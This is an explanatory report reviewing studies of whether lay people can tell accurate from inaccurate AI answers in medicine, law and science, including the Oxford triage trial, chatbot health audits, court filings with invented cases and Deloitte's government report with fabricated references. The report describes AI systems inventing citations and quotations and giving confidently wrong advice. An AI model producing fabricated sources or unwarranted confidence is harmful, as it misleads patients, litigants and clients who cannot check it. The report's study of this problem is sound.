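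The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure the improvement, so the improvement would probably be smaller in use. But even averaged over every cut-off they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an AUC of 0.649, compared with 0.589 with default explanations. Results were similar for another 81 people, who saw explanations that hedged in less formulaic language.

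The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed the answer as well as the tone. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered a question about two colliding carts, but when asked to write a short explanation of why it was unsure, it ended by giving a different option as the correct one.

Matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions on their own. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants were better able to recognise a doubtful answer, but they did not know enough to replace it. Recognising a doubtful answer would still help a tenant who can call an advocate.

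Readers also have to notice when a model expresses doubt or disagreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that most forms of pushback in models' replies did not reliably signal to people that a statement was inaccurate.

The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, according to UC Irvine (2025), the lead author's university, but it used models that are now old, namely GPT-3.5 from 2022, PaLM 2 from 2023 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Their confidence matched their accuracy better on MMLU than on harder tests, where they were generally overconfident. A newer model's confidence may therefore be a worse guide on hard questions, where readers most need one. The results for GPT-3.5 don't show how well people can judge the newer models' explanations.

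### Experts and skilled non-experts on the same questions

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, comes closer to comparing non-experts with experts. David Rein and colleagues designed it in 2023 so that searching the web would not be enough to answer the questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) restates the human results. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled non-experts got 34% right after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

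Models have since improved enormously. The recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which tests models on the hardest 198 questions.

| Who answered | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | All 448 | 34% |
| Best model in late 2023 | All 448 | 39% |
| Experts | All 448 | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, October 2026 | Diamond, 198 | 95.3% |
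| GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | Diamond, 198 | 96.3% |

The human scores of 65% and 34% are not directly comparable with recent models' Diamond scores, although Artificial Analysis prints them side by side. According to Vals AI, another company that tests models, a question entered the Diamond set only if the expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. This rule guaranteed that the validators were right on every Diamond question and that the non-experts were mostly wrong. The scores therefore can't show that GPT-6 Astra beats experts by 31 points, though *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that leading models passed the expert range within about a year of the test's creation. By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation.

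GPQA's participants also answered the questions themselves rather than judging a model's answers. Checking can be much easier than answering, as when someone substitutes a proposed solution into an equation. But if a skilled person picks the right option only a third of the time after half an hour of searching, she has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer that comes with a good explanation. The 31-point difference between experts and non-experts is therefore indirect evidence of a large verification gap on these questions, at least in 2023.

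### What changes when the model is usually right

Suppose that readers accept 80% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. If accepting and rejecting were their only two levels of confidence, their AUC would be 0.575, a little below what Steyvers and colleagues found with default explanations. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

$$\frac{0.65\,(1-a)}{0.80\,a + 0.65\,(1-a)}$$

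The table applies these rates to 2,000 answers from each of two models. One is 55% accurate, like GPT-3.5 on its selected questions, and the other is 95% accurate, close to the best scores on GPQA Diamond.

| | 55% accurate model | 95% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 880 | 1,520 |
| Correct answers rejected | 220 | 380 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 585 | 65 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 315 | 35 |
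| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 40% | 4% |
| Share of rejected answers that are correct | 41% | 92% |

Readers were ten times less likely to be misled by an answer they accepted from the stronger model than by one they accepted from the weaker model, but their own judgment contributed almost nothing to this difference. If they had accepted every answer, 45% would have been wrong with the weaker model and 5% with the stronger. Their judgment reduced the error rate by about five percentage points with the weaker model and one with the stronger.

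Deferring to the stronger model is much more reasonable, because 92% of the answers these readers reject are correct. Someone with no other help would usually do better to accept its answers, unless acting on a wrong one would harm her far more than ignoring a right one.

But the readers still accept 65 of every 100 wrong answers, since the calculation holds that rate fixed. In practice the rate might rise, because a better model's remaining mistakes may be subtler and people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. It could also fall if the better model explains itself more clearly. Only a new test with readers could show which way it moves.

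The tenant also needs to know how accurate the model is on questions like hers. A score of 95% on graduate-level science is weak evidence that it will be right about notice periods in New South Wales, where all three chatbots that Ross tested made mistakes.

### Why one figure does not carry over

The choice of questions changes the result, even with the same model and the same type of question. GPT-4o-mini's own confidence had an AUC of 0.85 on the 5,000 trivia questions and 0.78 on the selected ones. Moving to another field changes much more, since a tenant cannot test a legal argument before relying on it the way a programmer can test code.

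Time and tools can change the result for both groups. Steyvers and colleagues told the people judging trivia answers not to look anything up, though many could probably have found the mistakes with a search engine. On GPQA, non-experts scored only nine points above chance after half an hour of searching. Having the text of the statute might help a tenant catch a wrong notice period, but she might still miss an exception in another act.

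Restrictions on experts can make the gap look smaller than it is in practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a test in which 21 physicians correctly diagnosed an average of 20% of difficult published cases. They were generalists, and they could not use search engines or consult colleagues, which doctors normally do when a case puzzles them. If those physicians had checked an AI's diagnoses under the same conditions, they might have seemed little better at it than non-experts.

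## Medical answers judged by patients

Medicine has some of the closest attempts at this kind of measurement. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply. The language model GPT-3 answered the same questions, and about 300 members of the public judged a selection of the doctors' answers and the model's.

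### How physicians graded the answers

Four physicians first judged whether GPT-3's answers were accurate. They could say yes, no or "maybe", meaning the information was open to debate or depended heavily on the patient's situation. The researchers called an answer high-accuracy if no physician said no and at most two said maybe. Under this rule, 56% of the answers were high-accuracy and the other 44% were low-accuracy.

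One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to, which sounds careful to a reader who doesn't know what the surgery is for.

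### What the public thought of them

Each participant read ten answers, drawn from 30 by doctors and 60 by GPT-3, of which 30 were high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy. One group of 98 guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and was right about half the time. A second group of 96 rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They judged validity with a yes or no and rated everything else from 1 to 5.

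| Participants' rating | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Answer is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Answer is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

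The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on validity, trust and completeness, but the differences were not statistically significant. The high-accuracy answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on all three measures. Participants were about equally willing to follow the advice whichever kind of answer it came from.

The comparison between GPT-3's high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers is more informative about the verification gap. Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

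The 87% should not be read as a false positive rate. Three maybes and a yes were enough to class an answer as low-accuracy, so physicians may have found no error in some of those answers. GPT-3 also answered each question only once, so the high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers were to different questions, and the questions with low-accuracy answers may have been harder.

The doctors' answers set a fairly low standard for comparison. They were short replies on a web forum, and some seemed hurried. One about taping fingers contains several misspellings. Participants said they understood the doctors' answers less well than GPT-3's. The two sets of answers did not differ significantly in length or in a standard readability score, but that score is based on word and sentence length and doesn't account for spelling. Participants may have preferred GPT-3's answers partly because the writing was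 tidier.

### Labels and hidden sources

In the third experiment, the researchers told each of 100 participants that the answers came from a doctor, AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, choosing the label at random. Trust in the high-accuracy answers averaged 4.55 when participants thought a doctor had written them and 4.10 under either of the other labels. The label had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers. Willingness to follow the low-accuracy advice averaged 3.69 under both the "doctor" and "AI" labels, so this study provides little evidence that labelling an answer as AI makes people more careful with a bad one.

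Knowing the source seems to have mattered more to physicians. Three of the original four physicians, who knew which answers came from AI, also rated the doctors' answers. Six other physicians then rated both the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source. Each answer received three accuracy ratings, which added up to a score between 3 and 9.

| Physicians' average accuracy score | Doctors' answers | GPT-3's answers |
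|---|---|---|
| Source known | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Source hidden | 8.24 | 8.11 |

Physicians who did not know the source of the answers rated GPT-3's about as accurate as the doctors'. This raises a problem for the study's main claim, because the physicians who graded answers as high or low accuracy did know the source. They may have marked answers down for coming from an AI, in which case many of the low-accuracy answers were acceptable and the public was right to accept them. Or they may have read the AI's answers more suspiciously and found faults that the other six physicians missed. The data can't show which explanation is right, because different physicians did the two sets of ratings. But the two groups scored the doctors' answers almost identically, so the physicians who knew the source were not simply stricter about everything.

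The abstract also goes beyond what the experiment tested. Shekar and colleagues write that participants tended to follow "potentially harmful" advice and to seek unnecessary medical attention. But the participants only imagined being patients, and the physicians rated how accurate, complete and definitive the answers were, not whether they could cause harm or whether a doctor's visit was needed.

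### Readers who caught more of the errors

A more recent survey found lay readers much better at telling accurate medical advice from inaccurate advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot replies, ten accurate and five inaccurate, about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a feverish child. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate reply was accurate. The difference is 53 points, compared with eight in the GPT-3 study.

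The survey probably made errors easier to spot than they usually are. The researchers had an AI tool plant the errors, which may have been cruder than a chatbot's real mistakes. Participants also saw three replies about each complaint, two accurate and one not, and could go back and change their ratings. Outside the survey, a patient usually sees only one reply. The researchers judged the accuracy of the replies themselves, without asking a clinician.

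Even so, 36% of participants accepted the bad advice about a headache with disturbed vision, which can be an emergency, compared with only 11% for the bad advice about heartburn. Unlike in Hosking's experiment, tentative wording made little difference, and participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident with or without it.

### The Oxford trial

Both studies gave readers a finished answer to somebody else's question. Patients ask their own questions, and what they leave out can change the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the whole exchange in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

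Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, which described symptoms at home and included some irrelevant details. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the list.

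The researchers randomly assigned participants either to use one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it replies), or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
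| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group.

### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also checked which conditions the models mentioned during the conversations, which lets us divide the loss for conditions roughly in two. On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations.

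| Stage | A relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks to a participant | 68.6% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The loss was about 26 percentage points between the first and second stages and at least 34 between the second and third, so more than half of it came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

Poor information from participants explains only part of the first loss, and poor judgment only part of the second. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in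 very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because the researchers asked them for all the relevant conditions, which a participant might never have done.

Part of the second loss may have come from participants who recognised the right condition but didn't bother to write it down. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while the models had suggested 2.21. How well they chose among the suggestions is a better test of their judgment. The doctors' list included 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested and 38.7% of those the participants finally named. Someone who picked from the suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' own judgment added less than five points. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".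 Another held back a symptom to see whether the model's suggestions would fit it.

The loss was much smaller, about 12 points, for the course of action, which matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. The models alone recommended the wrong course 44% of the time, so a participant who supplied every detail and copied the model's advice would still often have been wrong. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

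A developer who tested only with simulated patients could easily have missed most of this. When the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient without medical knowledge, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as the human participants. Their scores also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

### The audit of five chatbots

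How much patients' judgment matters depends on how often the answers are wrong, and a widely reported audit in *BMJ Open* found problems in about half. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 30% of the replies somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). A reply was problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm.

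The chatbots did much better on closed questions, which often had one correct answer, than on open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list. The percentages work out to 49 highly problematic replies, and BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* attributes 40 of them to open-ended prompts. The replies were consistently confident, with few caveats, and the chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions.

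The researchers wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, and they concede that this may have overstated the problem. They also used the free versions available at the time, which may have been worse than the paid ones. The technology site Stuff replies that most people use the free versions and that most health questions are not carefully worded. The point about free versions is a good one, but the point about wording is weaker, because a carelessly worded question is different from one designed to draw out a bad answer. The audit is useful for showing how chatbots handle topics where misinformation is common, but it does not give the error rate for ordinary questions.

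Draelos and colleagues came closer to that in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025). Physicians evaluated 888 replies to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. The share of problematic replies ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe replies ranged from 5% to 13%. These rates are lower than in the BMJ Open audit but still high. The two studies used different criteria and mostly different topics, so the wording of the prompts may not explain the difference.

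### Newer models

GPT-3 and GPT-4o are far behind the models people use now. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four newer systems (ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity) on a wrist injury, with 11 replies from each. Eight of the 44 replies, all from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice. These results are encouraging, though they cover only one injury.

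References have been slower to improve. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2's rate of invented references ranged from 18% to 50%.

Both studies audited the chatbots' answers, so they don't show whether a patient would have noticed the mistakes. Better answers should help patients who accept whatever they read. They would do less to reduce the losses in the Oxford trial, where models given the full scenario already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it's unclear whether people using them will do better.

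### Compared with a web search, or with nothing

A patient who asks a chatbot may otherwise have only a web search or no help at all, so even a flawed answer could leave her better off.

The Oxford trial is direct evidence on how chatbots compare with a web search, since most of its control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. People who used the chatbots decided where to seek care about as well as the control group did, but were worse at working out what was wrong. The trial therefore doesn't support the claim that chatbots beat a web search, at least with the models of 2024.

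Most of the evidence in favour of chatbots concerns the quality of their answers. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a study by Ayers and colleagues in which health professionals compared chatbot and physician replies to 195 questions from the public and preferred the chatbot's for both quality and empathy. It also describes a trial in which AMIE, a system built for diagnostic conversations, performed strongly in a comparison with 20 primary care physicians across 159 scenarios.

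AMIE is the more relevant of the two because it asks useful follow-up questions, as a doctor would, which could bring out some of what patients forget to mention. But it talked to trained actors, who may describe symptoms more completely than a worried patient would. Neither study tested whether patients can tell which advice to follow, which is where the larger loss in the Oxford trial occurred.

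Comparing chatbot advice with no advice is harder, because the Oxford trial had no group that went without help. Its participants could also use a free, reliable health website. *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure* relays a warning that chatbots already serve as informal triage in low- and middle-income countries, where people can mistake fluency for authority. Some of those people have no clinic nearby and no good health website in their own language. They have the most to gain from a chatbot that is usually right, but would also find it hardest to learn when it is wrong.

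## Legal advice and consulting reports judged by clients

Unlike the medical studies, most research on legal advice does not first establish which answers are right. It measures only whether people would act on what they read.

### Willingness to act on legal advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with people living in the UK. The researchers wrote 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property, inspired by questions on Reddit. ChatGPT-4o answered all 18, and three UK lawyers each answered the six in their own field. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine of ChatGPT's answers and nine of the lawyers'. For each answer, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on it, from 1 to 9.

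| Experiment | Participants | Source of advice | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 78 | Hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When participants did not know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. The second experiment replicated this result, with a difference about half as large. When participants knew the source, the difference was not significant.

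ChatGPT's ratings were slightly higher with the label than without it, and the lawyers' ratings rose more, so the results do not suggest that the labels made people warier of ChatGPT. The evidence that the labels had any effect is also weak, because the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if the labels changed people's preference as if they did not.

In the third experiment, 110 other people judged whether ChatGPT or a lawyer had written each answer. Their AUC was 0.59, so they could tell the sources apart slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues found the same AUC for a different task, telling GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones.

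ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, so a simple preference for longer answers does not explain the result. ChatGPT's answers were also harder to read. They scored 72 ("very difficult") on Lix, a readability measure based on sentence length and the share of long words, while the lawyers' answers scored 57 ("difficult"). Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not vary complexity separately from content.

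Two features of the study's design may have helped ChatGPT. Three of its answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer", and the researchers removed these phrases only for the third experiment. The lawyers were also unpaid and had to write one-paragraph summaries, which they would rarely give a client.

### Acting on advice of unknown accuracy

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether any of the advice was correct, so the preference for ChatGPT may or may not have been justified. In one of their problems, a council has rejected someone's planned metal fence and told them to build a timber one. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence of permitted height needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Someone following ChatGPT's advice would probably order timber, while someone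 following the lawyer's would find out whether the house was in a conservation area.

In another problem, a man has a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns something else. To a lay reader, "I presume" may sound less sure than ChatGPT's explanation, even though the lawyer had noticed a problem with the citation that ChatGPT missed. Each participant saw only one answer to each problem, so none could see that the two answers disagreed.

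The experiments measured only willingness to act on the advice, which was high for both sources. The participants' preference would lead to more mistakes if ChatGPT's advice was wrong more often than the lawyers', and fewer if it was wrong less often.

Polished writing can also mislead experts at first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had language models write judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The judgments initially looked formally correct even to the expert jury, but none proved consistent, logically sound and grounded in the right provisions.

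Newer systems still make confident legal mistakes. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law, where an amendment had changed the rules. The rate of high-confidence errors was 6.7% for ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Meta AI often applied the old rules, and a client would have to know about the amendment to notice that mistake.

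### The closest test with known answers

A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none in which lay clients judged legal advice that lawyers had already marked right or wrong. The closest was *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on reporting illegal social media posts. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, had to pick the provision of German law that each post broke.

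One group of 150 people saw a single AI suggestion with a short rationale for each of two illegal posts. The suggestion was right for one post and wrong for the other. Participants chose the correct provision 86.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46.0% when it was wrong. They therefore followed the wrong suggestion at most 54% of the time, at least 33 points less often than the right one. That difference is much better than the eight points in the GPT-3 study of medical answers, but below the 53 in Denecke and Gabarron's survey.

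Participants made the most mistakes when the suggested provision was close to the right one, and the fewest when it was irrelevant. The tenant's 90-day reply is close in this way, because it has the right kind of notice but the wrong period.

A second group of 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. They were right 74.0% of the time when the AI favoured the wrong provision and 82.0% of the time when it favoured the right one. The second figure was not significantly different from the first group's rate. They took a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204 for the first group.

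Both groups always had the correct provision among the options on the screen, an advantage the tenant lacks. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the remaining participants may have been more careful than average.

### How people say they check

JUSTICE, a British law-reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people about their use of chatbots for legal problems. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of them had asked a chatbot about it. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users used 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else.

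In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 first-hand reports on Reddit from people who had used AI on their own legal problems. Only about 17% mentioned checking the output independently, for example with a legal source, a professional or another model. In about 20%, the person asked other Reddit users to assess the output while there was still time to change course.

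The two findings can both be true. People who used several sources may not have used them to check the chatbot's answer, and people who did check it may not have said so on Reddit. Some of the people JUSTICE surveyed used a chatbot to check their solicitor.

A good result is also weak evidence that the advice was right. One Reddit user sent a landlord a letter in legal language, and the landlord waived a fee within minutes. He may have recognised a sound claim, or he may have been another non-expert impressed by the letter. Owens and colleagues found that users reported a favourable outcome in 50% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 26% where the opponent had one. The first figure comes from just 18 disputes, and opponents with lawyers may have had stronger cases. Still, we would expect this pattern if some letters worked because the recipient could not check them.

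### Invented citations in court

Court filings get more scrutiny than letters because opponents and judges can look up the cited cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented cases and quotations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at an estimated 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them written in 2025. The total had reached 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to a blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

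An analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison, found that people without lawyers account for most of the American cases. *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds*, a summary of a later study on the news aggregator thenote.app, puts their share at over 60%. Lawyers make the same mistake, and Stanford CIS (2025) counted 114 American cases involving lawyers or their staff.

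These litigants seem overrepresented in the database, since they file only about a third of new federal civil lawsuits and appeals, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. But the database also covers state courts, where many more people appear without a lawyer. These litigants may also rely on AI more, or face opponents who are quicker to check their citations.

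We also found no tally of who noticed the errors. Charlotin's database lists the party who used AI, the type of error and the penalty, but has no column for who caught the error. Some entries do include this information. In an Israeli case from May 2025, Charlotin notes that the judge pointed out the problem, and the court denied the motion.

A case enters the database only if the error reaches a court filing, an opponent or the court notices it, a judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision or hears about it from a reader. The 1,545 cases could therefore be half of all filings with invented material, or one in a hundred. The rapid growth in cases may mean that litigants are making more errors, that courts are catching more of them, or both.

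The database also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out that a cited case does not exist, but noticing that a real rule has an exception takes more knowledge. The University of Sussex housing clinic's client had eight claims that were no longer feasible, but they concerned real problems, so a search for fake cases would not have caught them. If a tenant moves out because of bad advice, there is no filing to check.

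Many litigants in these cases submitted material they had not checked properly, but the cases do not show how often litigants do this or how many would have found the errors if they had looked.

They also don't show how much harm AI did to people who would have gone to court alone anyway. The ABA Journal cites a study in which plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of their federal cases between 1998 and 2017, mostly before chatbots could have helped or hurt them. Fines are a new risk, but apparently still an uncommon one. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found that at least 24 American litigants without lawyers in Charlotin's database had been fined since the second half of 2023.

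### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Even clients with far more money than a tenant sometimes miss invented sources. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the department published it that month.

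Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, as Accounting Times relates. He alerted the media, and on 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors. Correspondence later released by DEWR, as the department is known, gives these examples:

- The report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. She confirmed that neither exists, though she had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law.
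- It cited an article by Carolyn Adams in a real law journal, but the article does not appear to exist.
- It cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to support a point about software design. The article is about attaching conditions to welfare payments.

Fortune (2025) also reported a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte later corrected its summary of a Federal Court case.

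In a letter to the finance department on 2 September, Deloitte acknowledged that generative AI had probably contributed to the errors. Its staff had used AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. DEWR had approved AI tools for analysing computer code, but complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors. On 8 September DEWR demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract value. Deloitte repaid it.

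### Which checks the report would have passed

The fabricated references had most of the features that a reader without legal training might look for. The table shows how some likely checks turn out for the examples in the journalist's email.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the report from a reputable firm? | Pass |
| Does it cite sources for its claims? | Pass |
| Do the citations include a year and page numbers? | Pass |
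| Are the named authors real people who work in the field? | Pass |
| Are the publisher and journals real? | Pass |
| Do the books and articles exist under the titles given? | Fail for Crawford, Adams and Carney |
| Does the source support the claim? | Fail for Carney, the only real source of the four |

The first five checks are quick, and the report passes all of them. A non-expert could do the sixth by looking up each reference in a library catalogue, so the department could have found the missing books without a welfare lawyer. But this is slow in a long report and seems pointless if nobody suspects a problem. Rudge had reason to suspect one because he knew the people whose work the report cited. The seventh check is the hardest because it requires reading and understanding the source.

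These checks don't establish whether the report's recommendations are sound. Deloitte maintained that its corrections did not affect the findings, and a department spokesman agreed that the substance stood. A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a foundation. That goes too far, because a recommendation can be right even if its footnote is wrong. But Deloitte's assurance is not strong evidence either, because Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review behind it. The department would have to pay another expert to examine the analysis to find out whether the recommendations are sound.

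Unlike the tenant, the department could hold Deloitte to a contract, but it asked for a refund only after an outsider had found the errors.

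## Scientific and technical answers judged by outsiders

The department had no answer key for Deloitte's recommendations, but many scientific and technical answers can be tested. Researchers can check whether a circuit counts in a given order, or run an experiment to see whether an idea works. They can then compare people's opinions of an AI answer with the result, and they have done so with both specialists and students.

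### Students and circuit diagrams

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates to judge AI answers to ten questions about digital logic, the branch of electronics behind computer chips. All the students were taking a course on the subject or had recently finished one. For each question, they compared answers from two of three models (GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku) and said whether one, both or neither was correct.

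On the first seven questions, none of the models matched the official solution, but the students marked a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgments.

One question showed a circuit that stores three binary digits and asked in what order it counts. The official answer is 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and back to 0. GPT and Claude gave 0 to 7 in order, as a standard textbook counter would, and Gemini gave 0 to 5. Tracing the wiring through one step should have raised doubts, because the circuit goes directly from 0 to 6.

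The 68% is the share of judgments in which students accepted at least one of two wrong answers, so the false positive rate is between 34% and 68%. A student who picked one model accepted one wrong answer and rejected the other. The rate would therefore be 34% if all of these judgments named a single model, and 68% if all of them named both.

The study is also small and loosely controlled. The students knew which model had written each answer and chose which models to compare, so some may have favoured a familiar brand. Perplexity, an AI system, marked the answers against the official solutions, and the researchers report no statistical tests. On two of the seven questions, the models designed circuits that worked as required but broke the wiring conditions, so a student who called them correct was partly right. The researchers also name GPT-5.2 Pro in the methods but GPT-4 in the analysis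 of the counter question.

The exact percentage therefore deserves little weight, but the pattern of errors is informative. All three models correctly answered the last two questions, which asked for standard textbook designs. A student who trusted an answer because it looked like the textbook would have been right on those two questions but wrong about the counter.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

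Even specialists often have to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. In an earlier experiment, language-technology researchers rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and scored the AI's ideas higher. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then paid 43 researchers to carry out one randomly assigned idea each. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of these ideas, and people had produced 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. A group of 58 specialists reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

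| Average score, 1 to 10 | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. The AI's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but that difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The study therefore shows that specialists had overrated the AI's ideas when they judged them on paper, but not that those ideas were worse than people's.

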